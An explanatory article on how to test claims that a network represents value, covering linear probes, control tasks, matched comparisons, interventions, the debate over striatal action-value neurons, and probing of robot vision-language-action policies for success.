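# Testing the claim that a model internally represents value: decodability, matched controls and effects on behaviour

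## What it means to say that a model represents value

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, the value of a situation is the total reward the program can expect from that point on. Neuroscientists adopted the idea to explain how animals choose between actions. More recently, researchers have looked for value inside robot controllers and language models that were not trained to estimate it. They record the network's internal activity, fit a small predictor to it, and check whether the predictor can tell attempts that will succeed from those that will fail. It often can, and researchers usually conclude that the model "represents value".

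That conclusion combines several claims, and the experiment supports only the weakest of them. A network may contain information about success that has no effect on what the network does. The apparent information about success may also be information about something else, such as how hard the task is.

### Expected return, chance of success, preference

Take an agent that at each step finds itself in a state $s$, chooses an action $a$ and receives a reward $r$. Its policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which it chooses. The state value is the expected sum of future rewards when the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$:

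$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The action value adds one condition, that the agent takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ only afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

Averaging $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the actions that the policy would choose in $s$ gives back $V^\pi(s)$. Either one is a value function.

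The superscript in $V^\pi$ denotes the policy, and a state has value only under some policy. A half-open drawer is a promising state for a good robot controller and a poor one for a clumsy controller. So anyone who claims that a model represents value has to specify which policy the expectation is taken under. $V^\pi(s)$ is a single number for the present state, so it is not enough for choosing an action. Choosing requires $Q$ for each available action, or $V$ for the state that each action leads to.

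In much of the work on robots and language models, there is no reward during an attempt, only success or failure at the end. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for everything else, and $\gamma$ is 1, the state value equals the probability of success, so the probability of success is a special case of expected return. With discounting, the value also depends on how long success takes. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a certain success 100 steps away has a value of about 0.37, the same as a 37% chance of immediate success.

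In practice, the researcher doesn't know the probability, so they label every state in a recorded attempt with that attempt's outcome (perhaps discounted) and train the predictor on those labels. Each label is a value-like target. It is one draw from a distribution whose average is the value, and it depends on the policy that produced the recordings.

Preference differs from expected return. A system's preferences show in what it picks when it has options, and a researcher can summarise many picks as a score for each option without referring to reward. A badly built chess program might sacrifice its queen whenever it can, even though the sacrifices lose games. It ranks those moves high despite their low expected return. A probe that predicts the program's picks therefore provides information about its choices, but not about its chances of winning.

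### Probes and their scores

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which passes a vector of numbers on to the next. The vector at a given layer is the hidden state, $h$. A probe is a small model that takes $h$ as its input and predicts some label; the researcher trains the probe and leaves the network itself frozen. Most probes are linear:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

The weight vector $w$ is the probe's readout direction, which need not be the direction in which $h$ moves when value changes.

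Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, presented such probes as a general tool for examining deep networks and compared them to thermometers measuring temperature at many places at once. They fitted a linear classifier to each layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, to predict what the picture showed. The classifiers' error fell almost continuously, from 94% at an early layer to 31% near the end.

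For a numerical target such as discounted success, the usual score is $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that the probe accounts for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always predicts the average $\bar{y}$ scores 0, and a worse probe scores below 0. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of items with different labels in which the probe gives the higher score to the item with the higher label, with half credit for a tie. It ignores the size of the errors. When the labels are success and failure and the pairs include every combination of one success with one failure, pairwise accuracy equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Guessing gives 50% on both pairwise accuracy and AUROC.

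All of these scores are informative only on held-out data, which the probe did not see in training, and they depend heavily on what the researcher holds out. Two consecutive frames of a robot video are nearly identical, so splitting by frame puts near-copies of the training data into the test set. Splitting by whole attempts avoids that. Splitting by task makes the test harder still, because the probe must predict success on tasks for which it has no examples. Decodability is how well the probe does on held-out data, and a report of it should name the split.

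### From decoding to use

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, separates four properties that an internal state can have: it carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, the information is in a usable format, and the system actually uses it. A state can have some of these properties without the others. The signal leaving the retina contains useful information about the identity of the object in view, but later stages must transform the signal before a linear readout can recover that identity. The texture of a maze's walls may be easy to decode from a rat's brain but irrelevant to finding the food. A state may also hold goal-relevant information in a convenient format while nothing downstream depends on it. A high score on a linear probe is therefore evidence that a state carries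 information in a usable format, but it doesn't show that the system uses that information.

Decodability is only the first stage of testing whether a model represents value. The next is the matched control, which addresses shortcuts: variables such as task identity, elapsed time or prompt wording that predict the target but are not value. The researcher lists the suspected shortcuts and compares only items that share them, such as two moments from the same task at the same time step, one from a successful attempt and one from a failed attempt. A probe that relied only on the shared variables can do no better than chance on such pairs, but a probe that beats chance may still be using a shortcut the researcher didn't think of.

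If the signal survives matching, researchers still need to test its effect on behaviour, which they can do in two separate ways. To test online utility, they use an outside program that collects several candidate actions, scores the outcome of each with the probe, and executes the best. If this succeeds more often than picking at random from the same candidates, the score is useful for choosing actions. To test use by the model, they intervene on the hidden state by removing the signal, or by adding a vector to strengthen it (known as steering), and check whether the network's own behaviour changes as the signal's supposed meaning predicts.

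Neither result implies the other. A selector can use a score to pick better candidates without changing which candidates the network produces. If the network's computation already depends on the signal, its candidates may all score about the same, so ranking them by that score gains nothing. The network may also depend on a wrong estimate, so that the intervention changes behaviour but selecting candidates by the estimate makes results worse. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) treat decoding, matching and online selection separately in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, their study of robot policies, because a positive result at one stage "motivates, but does not guarantee" one at the next.

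### Two tasks and two probes

A hypothetical example shows how far the scores can diverge. A robot attempts two tasks equally often. It succeeds in 90% of attempts to open a drawer and 10% of attempts to hang a cup on its hook. A probe on its hidden states detects only which task the robot is doing, so it predicts 0.9 for every drawer state and 0.1 for every cup state.

Half of all attempts succeed, so the outcome has a variance of 0.25. Within each task the probe's average squared error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so $R^2$ is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. In 81% of such pairs the success comes from the drawer task and the failure from the cup task, and the probe ranks them correctly. In 1% the tasks are reversed and the ranking is wrong. In the remaining 18% both attempts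 come from the same task and their scores tie. The AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90.

These figures don't change on held-out attempts, but on pairs matched for task every comparison is a tie, so the accuracy is 50%. The scores also can't help an outside selector choose an action for the cup, because every candidate gets 0.1. Many readers would take the held-out result alone as good evidence of a value signal.

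Suppose also that in both tasks the robot grips firmly in half of its attempts and loosely in the other half. With a firm grip, it succeeds at the drawer 100% of the time and at the cup 20% of the time. With a loose grip, it succeeds at the drawer 80% of the time and never at the cup. A different probe detects only the grip, not the task, so it predicts 0.6 for a firm grip and 0.4 for a loose one.

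| | Probe of task identity | Probe of grip |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy on pairs matched for task | 50% | 78% |
| Success at drawer and cup when a selector uses the score | 90% and 10% | 100% and 20%, if a firm grip is among the candidates |

Of the two probes, only the grip probe can improve what the robot does, even though it scores poorly on the standard measures.

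State value is higher at the drawer, so the task probe, which picks up this difference, gives a coarse estimate of $V$. Matching for task removes this real difference along with the shortcut, so it tests a stricter claim, that the hidden state distinguishes better states from worse ones within a task.

The example also shows why matching should come before intervention. Deleting task identity from the robot's hidden states will make its behaviour collapse, because the controller will no longer have information about which task to do. An experimenter who skipped the matched control would report that the network uses its value signal, even though the deleted signal was task identity.

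### Why decoding is cheap

A network's hidden state is a function of its input (for a language model, the input includes the words it has already generated). If the function is deterministic, as Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, points out for language models, the hidden state cannot hold any information that the input lacks. Alain and Bengio made the same point with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then

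$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Each layer can lose information about the original picture and can never add any. What improves from layer to layer is the form. Their illustration sets a photograph of a lion beside the same sort of data printed as hexadecimal code: the code contains more information, but only the photograph is any use to someone who has to run.

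If the prompt and the camera image are enough to estimate the chance of success, a probe that finds this estimate in the hidden state shows only that the estimate is available in a simple form at that layer. Training may have contributed little even to that. Alain and Bengio probed a small digit-recognition network before training it, and the probes' error still fell from 8% to 2% as the digits passed through layers of random weights. Any claim about what a model has learned therefore needs a baseline probe on an untrained network or on a random transformation of the input.

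A probe can also score well by learning the task itself instead of relying on what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect. They trained probes to label each word's part of speech from the word vectors of ELMo, a language model popular at the time. For a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that it kept in all contexts. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them word by word. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one, which suggests that the larger probe's high accuracy reveals much less about ELMo.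 ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second but clearly worse selectivity, so the two measures ranked the layers in opposite order.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this recipe because a word such as "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but always has the same label in the control task. The best model for the control therefore only memorises, and the task hardly resembles language. The choice of random labels matters even more when probing for value. Shuffling outcomes across attempts would not expose the task-identity probe from the drawer-and-cup example, because the probe would fall to chance on the shuffled labels and so look selective. Giving all attempts at the same task the same random outcome would expose it, because the probe would then do at least as well on the meaningless labels as on the real ones.

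Even a selective probe may find information that the model's task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on examples in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answers. A probe recovered tense from these networks about as well as from ordinary ones (82.8% against 82.9% in one architecture, with chance at 50%). Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the networks learned their word vectors from scratch, accuracy in that architecture dropped to about 63%, with or without the restriction. In another experiment, on artificial strings of letters, they inserted an irrelevant letter into half the strings at random, and a probe could still detect it well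 above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this useless information. Modern robot and language models are large and extensively pretrained, so incidental information should be most plentiful in them.

### Removing what the probe found

Removing a property from a model's hidden state might show whether the model uses it when decoding cannot. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Amnesic Probing* on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear classifier to find a grammatical property in the hidden state, removed the classifier's directions by projection, and trained a new classifier on what was left. They repeated this until no linear classifier did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label, then had BERT predict words from the altered state. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, since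 any damage to a hidden state may hurt performance.

A probe decoded coarse part of speech with 92% accuracy. Removing this information cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while the random control cut it only to 89.7%, so part of speech evidently mattered for word prediction. The beginnings of phrases were also easy to decode, with 85% accuracy compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label, but removing them barely changed word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%.

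This is the standard demonstration that a model can encode something without using it, but the figures only cover removing the property just before the step at which BERT predicts the word. Elazar and colleagues suggest, and go on to examine, that BERT may have processed phrase boundaries at an earlier stage. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's own training, removing phrase ends did lower accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions. The method also can't always isolate its target. Removing grammatical dependencies took 738 directions, and deleting that many at random was enough to bring accuracy down to 12%. Elazar and colleagues also found no correlation between how well a probe decoded a property and how much removing it hurt performance, but with six properties they could have detected only a very strong correlation.

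In *Probing Classifiers*, his critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) attributes the problem to researchers training the model on one task and the probe separately on another, then disregarding the model's original task. He contrasts the amnesic results with an earlier experiment in which researchers used a probe's gradients to adjust a language model's hidden states and the model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects, so models do use some of what probes find. Belinkov advises matching the test to the claim, and a claim that a model uses information calls for an intervention.

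### Which of these deserves the word "represents"

In machine learning, any hidden state counts as a representation of the input, so in that sense the claim that a model represents value is nearly trivial. Philosophers of cognitive science require more, and Harding (2023) adapts their ideas to language models in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. Under Harding's three criteria, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about that property, the system uses the information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

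The last criterion is meant to explain mistakes. In one of Harding's examples, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an internal state can represent "verb" when the word is a noun, and the rest of the network then processes the word as a verb. A test for value can follow the same pattern by finding hopeless states to which the probe gives a high score and checking how the model behaves in them. If it behaves as it would in a promising state, the error is in the model, and the probe has detected a misrepresentation. If it behaves as it would in a hopeless state, the error is probably in the probe.

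Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory and does not insist that they are necessary and sufficient. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses different criteria and does not separately require that misrepresentation be possible. The internal state must carry information that the system can exploit, exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the property, and the state must play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour can be robust without being successful, as when a person who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round reliably gets lost while still using the map. On this account, a model could represent the value of its actions and consistently choose the worse one.

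Both accounts require the state to play a causal role inside the system, so neither decodability nor a matched control is enough. An outside selector is harder to classify, because the network and the selector together form a system that does use the signal. A robot may therefore represent the value of its actions with a probe attached but not without it.

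## Neurons said to encode the value of an action

Neuroscientists reported "value neurons" in the striatum long before anyone reported them in language models. The striatum is a structure deep in the brain that receives dopamine signals and helps animals learn which actions bring reward. They claimed that some striatal neurons encode action values, meaning that each neuron's firing rate depends on how much reward one particular action is likely to bring, whether or not the animal takes that action. The claim was widely accepted until 2018, when two researchers showed that the usual analysis also detects action-value neurons in places where there cannot be any.

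### The standard analysis

*Representation of Action-Specific Reward Values in the Striatum* (Samejima et al., 2005) reports an early experiment in which two monkeys turned a handle left or right for water. Each turn produced a large or a small amount, and the chance of the large amount depended on the side. These chances stayed fixed for a block of 30 to 150 trials and then changed. In a "90-50" block, a left turn gave the large amount 90% of the time and a right turn 50%. The other blocks were 50-90, 50-10, 10-50 and 50-50.

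The blocks were meant to separate value from choice. Monkeys learn to prefer the left in both the 90-50 and the 50-10 block, but the value of a left turn is 0.9 in the first and 0.5 in the second. A neuron that encodes the value of turning left should fire differently in the 90-50 and 10-50 blocks, and about equally in the 50-10 and 50-90 blocks, even though the monkey prefers opposite sides in those two.

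For each of 142 neurons, Samejima and colleagues regressed the firing rate just before the turn against the two action values. The rate depended significantly on the left value alone in 24 neurons and on the right value alone in 31. They then excluded neurons whose firing also correlated with the monkey's choice or movement speed, which left 43 action-value neurons (30% of the 142).

An animal has to learn the reward probabilities by trial and error, so researchers more often use an estimate of what it has learned so far. They usually get this from Q-learning, a simple model in which each reward $R$ shifts the value of the action just taken:

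$$Q_i(t+1) = Q_i(t) + \alpha\,[R(t) - Q_i(t)]$$

The value of the other action stays the same. The model chooses action 1 with a probability that rises with the difference between the values:

$$P(\text{action 1}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (Q_1 - Q_2)}}$$

The researcher finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that best predict the animal's choices, computes $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ for every trial, and regresses the neuron's spike count $s$ on both:

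$$s(t) = b_0 + b_1 Q_1(t) + b_2 Q_2(t) + \varepsilon(t)$$

A neuron counts as an action-value neuron if exactly one of $b_1$ and $b_2$ is significant. With a 5% threshold on each coefficient, about 9.5% of unrelated neurons should pass by chance.

### Action-value neurons in the auditory cortex

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, tested this analysis on neurons whose relation to value they already knew. They simulated an animal learning the same four unequal pairs of probabilities that Samejima's monkeys faced, then simulated neurons that encoded one of the animal's action values. The analysis detected 42% of these neurons. It missed the rest mostly because of random variation in spike counts. They then applied the analysis to neurons unrelated to the simulated animal's values.

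| Neurons | Related to the action values? | Classed as action-value neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, encoding one action value | Yes | 42% |
| Simulated, with a randomly wandering firing rate | No | 42% |
| Motor cortex of a monkey doing another task | No | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | No | 23% |
| Basal ganglia of rats, paired with values from simulated sessions | No | 43% |

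Studies of the striatum had reported that between 12% and 40% of neurons encode action value, depending on the significance threshold. The basal ganglia recordings matter most because they came from the ventral striatum and a neighbouring structure, the ventral pallidum. The rats were learning from rewards during these recordings, but the values in the regression came from simulated sessions unrelated to what the rats were doing.

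### Why two drifting series correlate

Estimated values change slowly because each reward shifts them by only a fraction $\alpha$. Firing rates can also change slowly, for instance as an animal becomes tired or full. Suppose a neuron's rate drifts upwards during a session, and the left turn happens to bring more reward in the later blocks. High spike counts then coincide with high values for perhaps a hundred trials in a row. An ordinary significance test treats these trials as a hundred separate pieces of evidence, but they all reflect the same coincidence, since the rate could as easily have drifted down.

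The size of the error depends on how long each series "remembers" its past. Let $\rho_s(k)$ be the correlation between spike counts $k$ trials apart, and $\rho_Q(k)$ the same for the value. For a regression on a single value, in a long session where both series fluctuate around stable averages, the true variance of the slope for an unrelated neuron is larger than the test assumes by a factor of about

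$$F = 1 + 2\sum_{k \ge 1} \rho_s(k)\,\rho_Q(k)$$

Even a weak correlation between spike counts can produce many false positives if it persists over many trials. Suppose that, for trials up to 40 apart, the spike counts correlate at about 0.1 and the values at about 0.5, so that the product averages 0.05, and that there is no correlation beyond that. Then $F = 1 + 2 \times 40 \times 0.05 = 5$. The slope's standard deviation is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$ times what the test assumes, and an unrelated neuron passes the 5% threshold about 37% of the time.

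Collecting more trials doesn't remove the error. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks, the share of false action-value neurons did not fall, and in theory it rises if a neuron's firing rate follows a random walk. Removing the autocorrelation from one of the series does help. If the value is drawn independently on every trial, $\rho_Q(k)$ is zero at every gap and $F$ is 1, however much the neuron's firing rate drifts. The same problem applies to robots, because a robot's hidden states and its discounted chance of success both change gradually during an attempt.

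### Controls for drift

Two earlier studies, both from the group that later replied to the critique, had tried to deal with the problem. In one, the researchers compared each neuron with copies of itself with the spike counts shuffled within blocks. In the other, they added the neuron's recent spike counts to the regression as predictors. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found that both methods still produced too many false action-value neurons, because neither removes all of the slow drift.

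They proposed testing whether a neuron follows the action values of its own session more closely than those of sessions recorded on other days, as it should if it encodes an action value. The researcher regresses the same spike counts on the values from its own session and from many others, and the neuron passes only if the result for its own session is more extreme than nearly all the others. Like Hewitt and Liang's control task for probes, the test keeps the structure of the target while breaking its link to the data. In simulation, 29% of true action-value neurons passed, and neurons whose firing rates wandered randomly passed only at the chance rate.

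Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein then applied the permutation test to the 214 rat basal ganglia neurons, this time using the rats' own estimated values. The standard regression classified 32% as action-value neurons, at a threshold of 1% per coefficient. The permutation test classified 3.6%, when about 2% would pass by chance. The permutation test is stricter and misses some real action-value neurons, but if the simulation is a fair guide, it misses far too few to explain the fall from 32% to 3.6%.

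This result covers one dataset from the ventral striatum. Samejima's neurons were in the dorsal striatum, and Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein could not reanalyse the dorsal recordings because the raw data were not public. They say they are claiming only that nobody had yet shown that the striatum encodes action values, not that it doesn't encode them.

For new experiments, they recommend mixing the reward probabilities from trial to trial, with a coloured cue to tell the animal which pair applies. The researcher should then regress late-session spike counts on the true probabilities, because values estimated from behaviour still drift when the trials are mixed. In simulation, this design identified 59% of true action-value neurons and misclassified 8.5% of wandering neurons as action-value neurons, which is no more than chance.

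### When a policy signal passes for value

Even a neuron that doesn't drift can be misclassified. An animal can learn which action to prefer without estimating the reward from either one. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated such a learner, which stores a single number $W$:

$$P(\text{action 1}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-W}}, \qquad \Delta W = \alpha\,(2R - 1)\,(a - P)$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the learner took action 1 and 0 otherwise, and $R$ is 1 for a reward and 0 for none. Rewarded choices become more likely and unrewarded ones less likely. The learner has a policy but no action values, yet a researcher can still fit Q-learning to its choices and obtain plausible values for $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. In the fitted model, the probability of action 1 depends on $Q_1 - Q_2$, so a neuron that encodes this probability will correlate with both values, in opposite directions.

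The standard analysis should therefore find both coefficients significant and label the neuron a policy neuron. It did so for only 14% of the simulated policy neurons and labelled 38% as action-value neurons. The error arises because the analysis labels a neuron as action-value when exactly one coefficient is significant, which treats a coefficient that misses the threshold as if it were zero. If a policy neuron's signal is so weak relative to the noise that it has a one-in-three chance of passing each of two independent tests, it has an 11% chance of passing both and being labelled a policy neuron, but a 44% chance of passing exactly one and being labelled an action-value neuron.

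Many studies add the animal's choice to the regression to guard against this, but 36% of the simulated policy neurons were still classified as action-value neurons. Discarding every neuron that correlated with choice, much as Samejima and colleagues had done, still left 24% misclassified. A single choice is a poor measure of the policy, because an animal with a 70% preference for the left still goes right on three trials in ten.

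A better test uses the sum and the difference of the two values, because

$$\text{Cov}(Q_1 + Q_2,\; Q_1 - Q_2) = \text{Var}(Q_1) - \text{Var}(Q_2)$$

If the experimenter chooses reward probabilities with equal variances, their sum and difference are uncorrelated. A policy neuron should then follow only the difference, while a neuron that encodes the overall value of the situation should follow only the sum. An action-value neuron should follow both. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein required neurons to follow both in their mixed-trial design, 32% of simulated action-value neurons passed, as did 5% of policy neurons. They concede that the rule rests on an arbitrary definition. A neuron might respond to any weighted combination $aQ_1 + bQ_2$, and researchers have to decide which weights count as encoding an action value.

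Firing in real neurons can depend on both value and choice. *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* (2026) describes a monkey neuron that fired more for more valuable objects, but only when the monkey was about to choose the object. Its firing reflects the value of the chosen option rather than the value an action has whether or not the animal takes it.

### The reply

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, reanalysed their own earlier recordings, which included 2,613 neurons from eight regions of the rat brain. The rats had chosen between the two arms of a maze in blocks of about 40 trials. Four tests replaced the ordinary significance threshold:

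- Session permutation, the method from the 2018 critique, pairs each neuron with behaviour from other sessions.
- The pseudosession test pairs it with simulated behaviour, generated by a learning model fitted to the same rat.
- Two versions of phase randomisation keep the real behaviour and replace the neuron. They split its spike counts into slow and fast waves, keep the strength of each wave and randomise its timing, which produces a series that drifts as much as the original but at different moments.

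The pseudosession test and both versions of phase randomisation found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every region except the dorsolateral striatum, which had also failed the ordinary tests. Fewer regions passed session permutation, but they included the striatum, the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus.

Shin and colleagues argue that session permutation is too strict for their data. In their experiment, the better arm always switched sides between blocks, and blocks were of similar length, so the values in any two sessions tended to rise and fall together or move in opposite directions. A real action-value neuron will therefore also correlate with values from other sessions, which makes its correlation with values from its own session harder to distinguish. The argument is sound for this design, and it also applies to the pseudosession test because the simulated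 sessions copied the real block structure.

Their evidence that the tests avoid false positives is less complete. They checked this on simulated neurons whose correlation between neighbouring trials matched that of the real ones. But the underlying firing rate of these neurons kept only 80% of its deviation from its mean on each successive trial, so about 1% remained after 20 trials. Drift across a whole session lasts much longer. This difference probably explains why adding recent spike counts to the regression prevented false positives in their simulations but not for the wandering and recorded neurons in the 2018 study.

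The monkey recordings in the same paper avoid the problem of drift because the values of the options changed randomly from trial to trial. Three monkeys chose between a small juice reward and a larger one that often came later. Neurons in the striatum and prefrontal cortex still carried value signals. However, symbols on the screen showed the monkeys how long they would wait for each reward, and Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had already objected that neurons in such tasks may encode the value of a cue instead of the value of an action.

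Shin and colleagues concede much of the policy objection in their reply. Of the rat neurons that responded to an action value, 6% to 25%, depending on the region, were related to both the sum and the difference of the values, as the 2018 rule requires. Many more followed only the sum. In the ventral striatum and four cortical regions, signals for the sum and the difference were stronger than signals for individual action values. Shin and colleagues conclude that single neurons carry mixtures of these quantities in varying proportions.

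The reply therefore makes it unlikely that drift accounts for all the value-related activity in the striatum, but it gives much weaker support to the original claim that particular neurons there encode the value of particular actions. More recently, *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025) reported that stimulating dopamine neurons in mice was enough to create action-value signals in some striatal neurons. This finding is about where the signals come from. It again relies on values estimated with Q-learning, so the strength of the evidence depends on how well the analysis accounts for drift.

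### Stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex

None of these recordings shows whether the brain uses the signal. The clearest intervention was made in a different region, the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. Neurons there encode the value of goods on offer, such as a quantity of grape juice. In *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) passed electric current through this region while monkeys chose between two juices.

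Neurons for the two juices are intermingled, so an electrode can't stimulate one group alone. Ballesta and colleagues got round this with range adaptation: a neuron adjusts its sensitivity so that its firing covers whatever range of values is on offer. If the neuron for juice A fires at rate $r = r_0 + k\,V_A/\Delta V_A$, where $\Delta V_A$ is the range of A's value in that session, then extra firing of $\delta r$ has the same effect as raising A's value by

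$$\delta V_A = \frac{\delta r}{k}\,\Delta V_A$$

The same current should therefore add more value to the juice with the wider range of values. If the extra firing equals a tenth of each neuron's firing range, a juice whose value varies over 10 units gains 1 unit and one whose value varies over 5 units gains half a unit, so choices should shift towards the first juice.

Across 97 sessions with a weak current of 50 microamperes, the shift in choices correlated with the difference between the two ranges in both monkeys. The correlation was moderate, at about 0.34 with the monkeys pooled. A referee suggested another explanation in the published *Peer Review File*. Juices with wider ranges might also be the ones the monkey chose more often, and a monkey whose valuation had been disrupted might fall back on its usual choice. The correlation persisted in 31 sessions where the monkeys had split their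 choices almost evenly, which counts against this explanation.

In another experiment, monkeys saw the two offers one after the other. A strong current of at least 100 microamperes during the first offer pushed choices towards the second, and the same current during the second offer pushed them towards the first. The current also made choices more erratic, but only when applied during the second offer, when the monkey could compare the two. This evidence is less specific because a strong current may also affect nerve fibres that pass through the region, as Ballesta and colleagues acknowledged in their reply to the referees.

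The weak-current result is good evidence that the encoded values are used in making choices, because the coding scheme predicted which way choices would move, and general disruption would not obviously produce that pattern. But it doesn't settle the striatal claim, which is about another region and about the value of a movement, such as turning a handle to the left. The monkeys were valuing juices, which appeared on either side of the screen.

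Studies that silence the orbitofrontal cortex disagree about whether economic choice depends on it. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, silenced the medial part in rats and saw no change in the rats' choices. They had earlier found the same for the lateral part. As a positive control, they showed that silencing the medial part in the same rats disrupted another task known to depend on it. In mice, however, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found that silencing the lateral part severely disrupted choices between juices.

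Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed activity in both the dorsomedial striatum and part of the orbitofrontal cortex to make economic decisions. This shows that the striatum contributes to such decisions, but not what its neurons encode, because silencing it would also disrupt the choices of an animal whose striatum encoded only a policy.

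## Robot policies: decoding success and matching for task and time

The animals in the striatum experiments were learning from reward, so some trace of value in their brains would be no surprise. Many robot controllers have no such history, because their developers train them only to copy demonstrations. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs the robot's next movements. Copying demonstrations never requires it to estimate whether an attempt is going well. Zhang and colleagues found that linear probes can still predict success from the hidden states of several such policies. For one policy, the probe also works when the compared frames come from the same task and the same timestep. (They used that probe to choose the robot's actions too, which is a separate test.)

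They conclude that VLA policies already encode information about success. The evidence supports this, but it also supports much the same conclusion about image encoders that have never controlled a robot.

### The recordings and the label

The main experiment uses LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks such as opening a drawer, pushing a plate and putting a wine bottle on a rack. Zhang and colleagues took 311,719 frames from 1,400 recorded attempts, some successful and some not. In a successful attempt that lasts $T$ steps, the frame at step $t$ gets the label

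$$v_t = 0.99^{\,T-1-t}$$

and every frame of a failed attempt gets 0. The last frame of a success therefore has a label of 1, and the first frame of a 150-step success has 0.22. Zhang and colleagues call this a value-like target and don't claim that it is a true value function.

Every frame of a failed attempt is labelled zero, even those before the robot has made any mistake. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a failure detector trained without those early frames, since the robot may still be doing what it does in a success. That makes sense for detecting failures, but the data for estimating value should include them, because if half of the attempts that pass through a state fail, the average label there should reflect it. Including them adds noise, which limits the $R^2$ that any probe can reach.

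Value also depends on the policy, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how the failed attempts came about. They ran every network on the same recordings, so for most networks the labels describe how well a different controller performed.

The probe is a ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_t \left(v_t - w\cdot h_t - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$$

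Cross-validation sets the penalty $\lambda$. Zhang and colleagues tested each probe on new attempts at familiar tasks (the split by demonstration) and on new tasks (the split by task).

### Image encoders do nearly as well

| Input to the probe | $R^2$, split by demonstration | $R^2$, split by task |
|---|---|---|
| Pi0.5 (VLA policy) | 0.738 | 0.551 |
| OpenVLA (VLA policy) | 0.755 | 0.549 |
| DINOv2 (image encoder) | 0.690 | 0.510 |
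| CLIP (image encoder) | 0.675 | 0.510 |
| Random projection | 0.557 | 0.392 |
| Robot's own joint and gripper readings | 0.201 | 0.111 |
| Pi0 (VLA policy) | 0.304 | 0.070 |
| Progress through the attempt, $t/T$ | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| Task identity | −0.001 | −0.002 |

DINOv2 learned from unlabelled images and CLIP from images with captions. On new tasks they trail the best policies by only 0.04. Even that gap is hard to interpret, because each network's figure comes from its best layer, and the policies had several layers while DINOv2 and CLIP each had a single set of features. The results also have no uncertainty intervals, and only a few of the ten tasks can be in the test set.

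The random projection, which multiplies its input by fixed random numbers and learns nothing, reaches 71% of Pi0.5's $R^2$ on new tasks. Much of the score comes from the input, as with the untrained digit network that Alain and Bengio probed.

Zhang and colleagues regard the similar scores across networks as a strength, since they show that the finding doesn't depend on one model. That's right if the claim is that success is decodable, but the similarity weakens a claim about what robot policies represent, because success can evidently be decoded almost as well from a network that was never trained to act.

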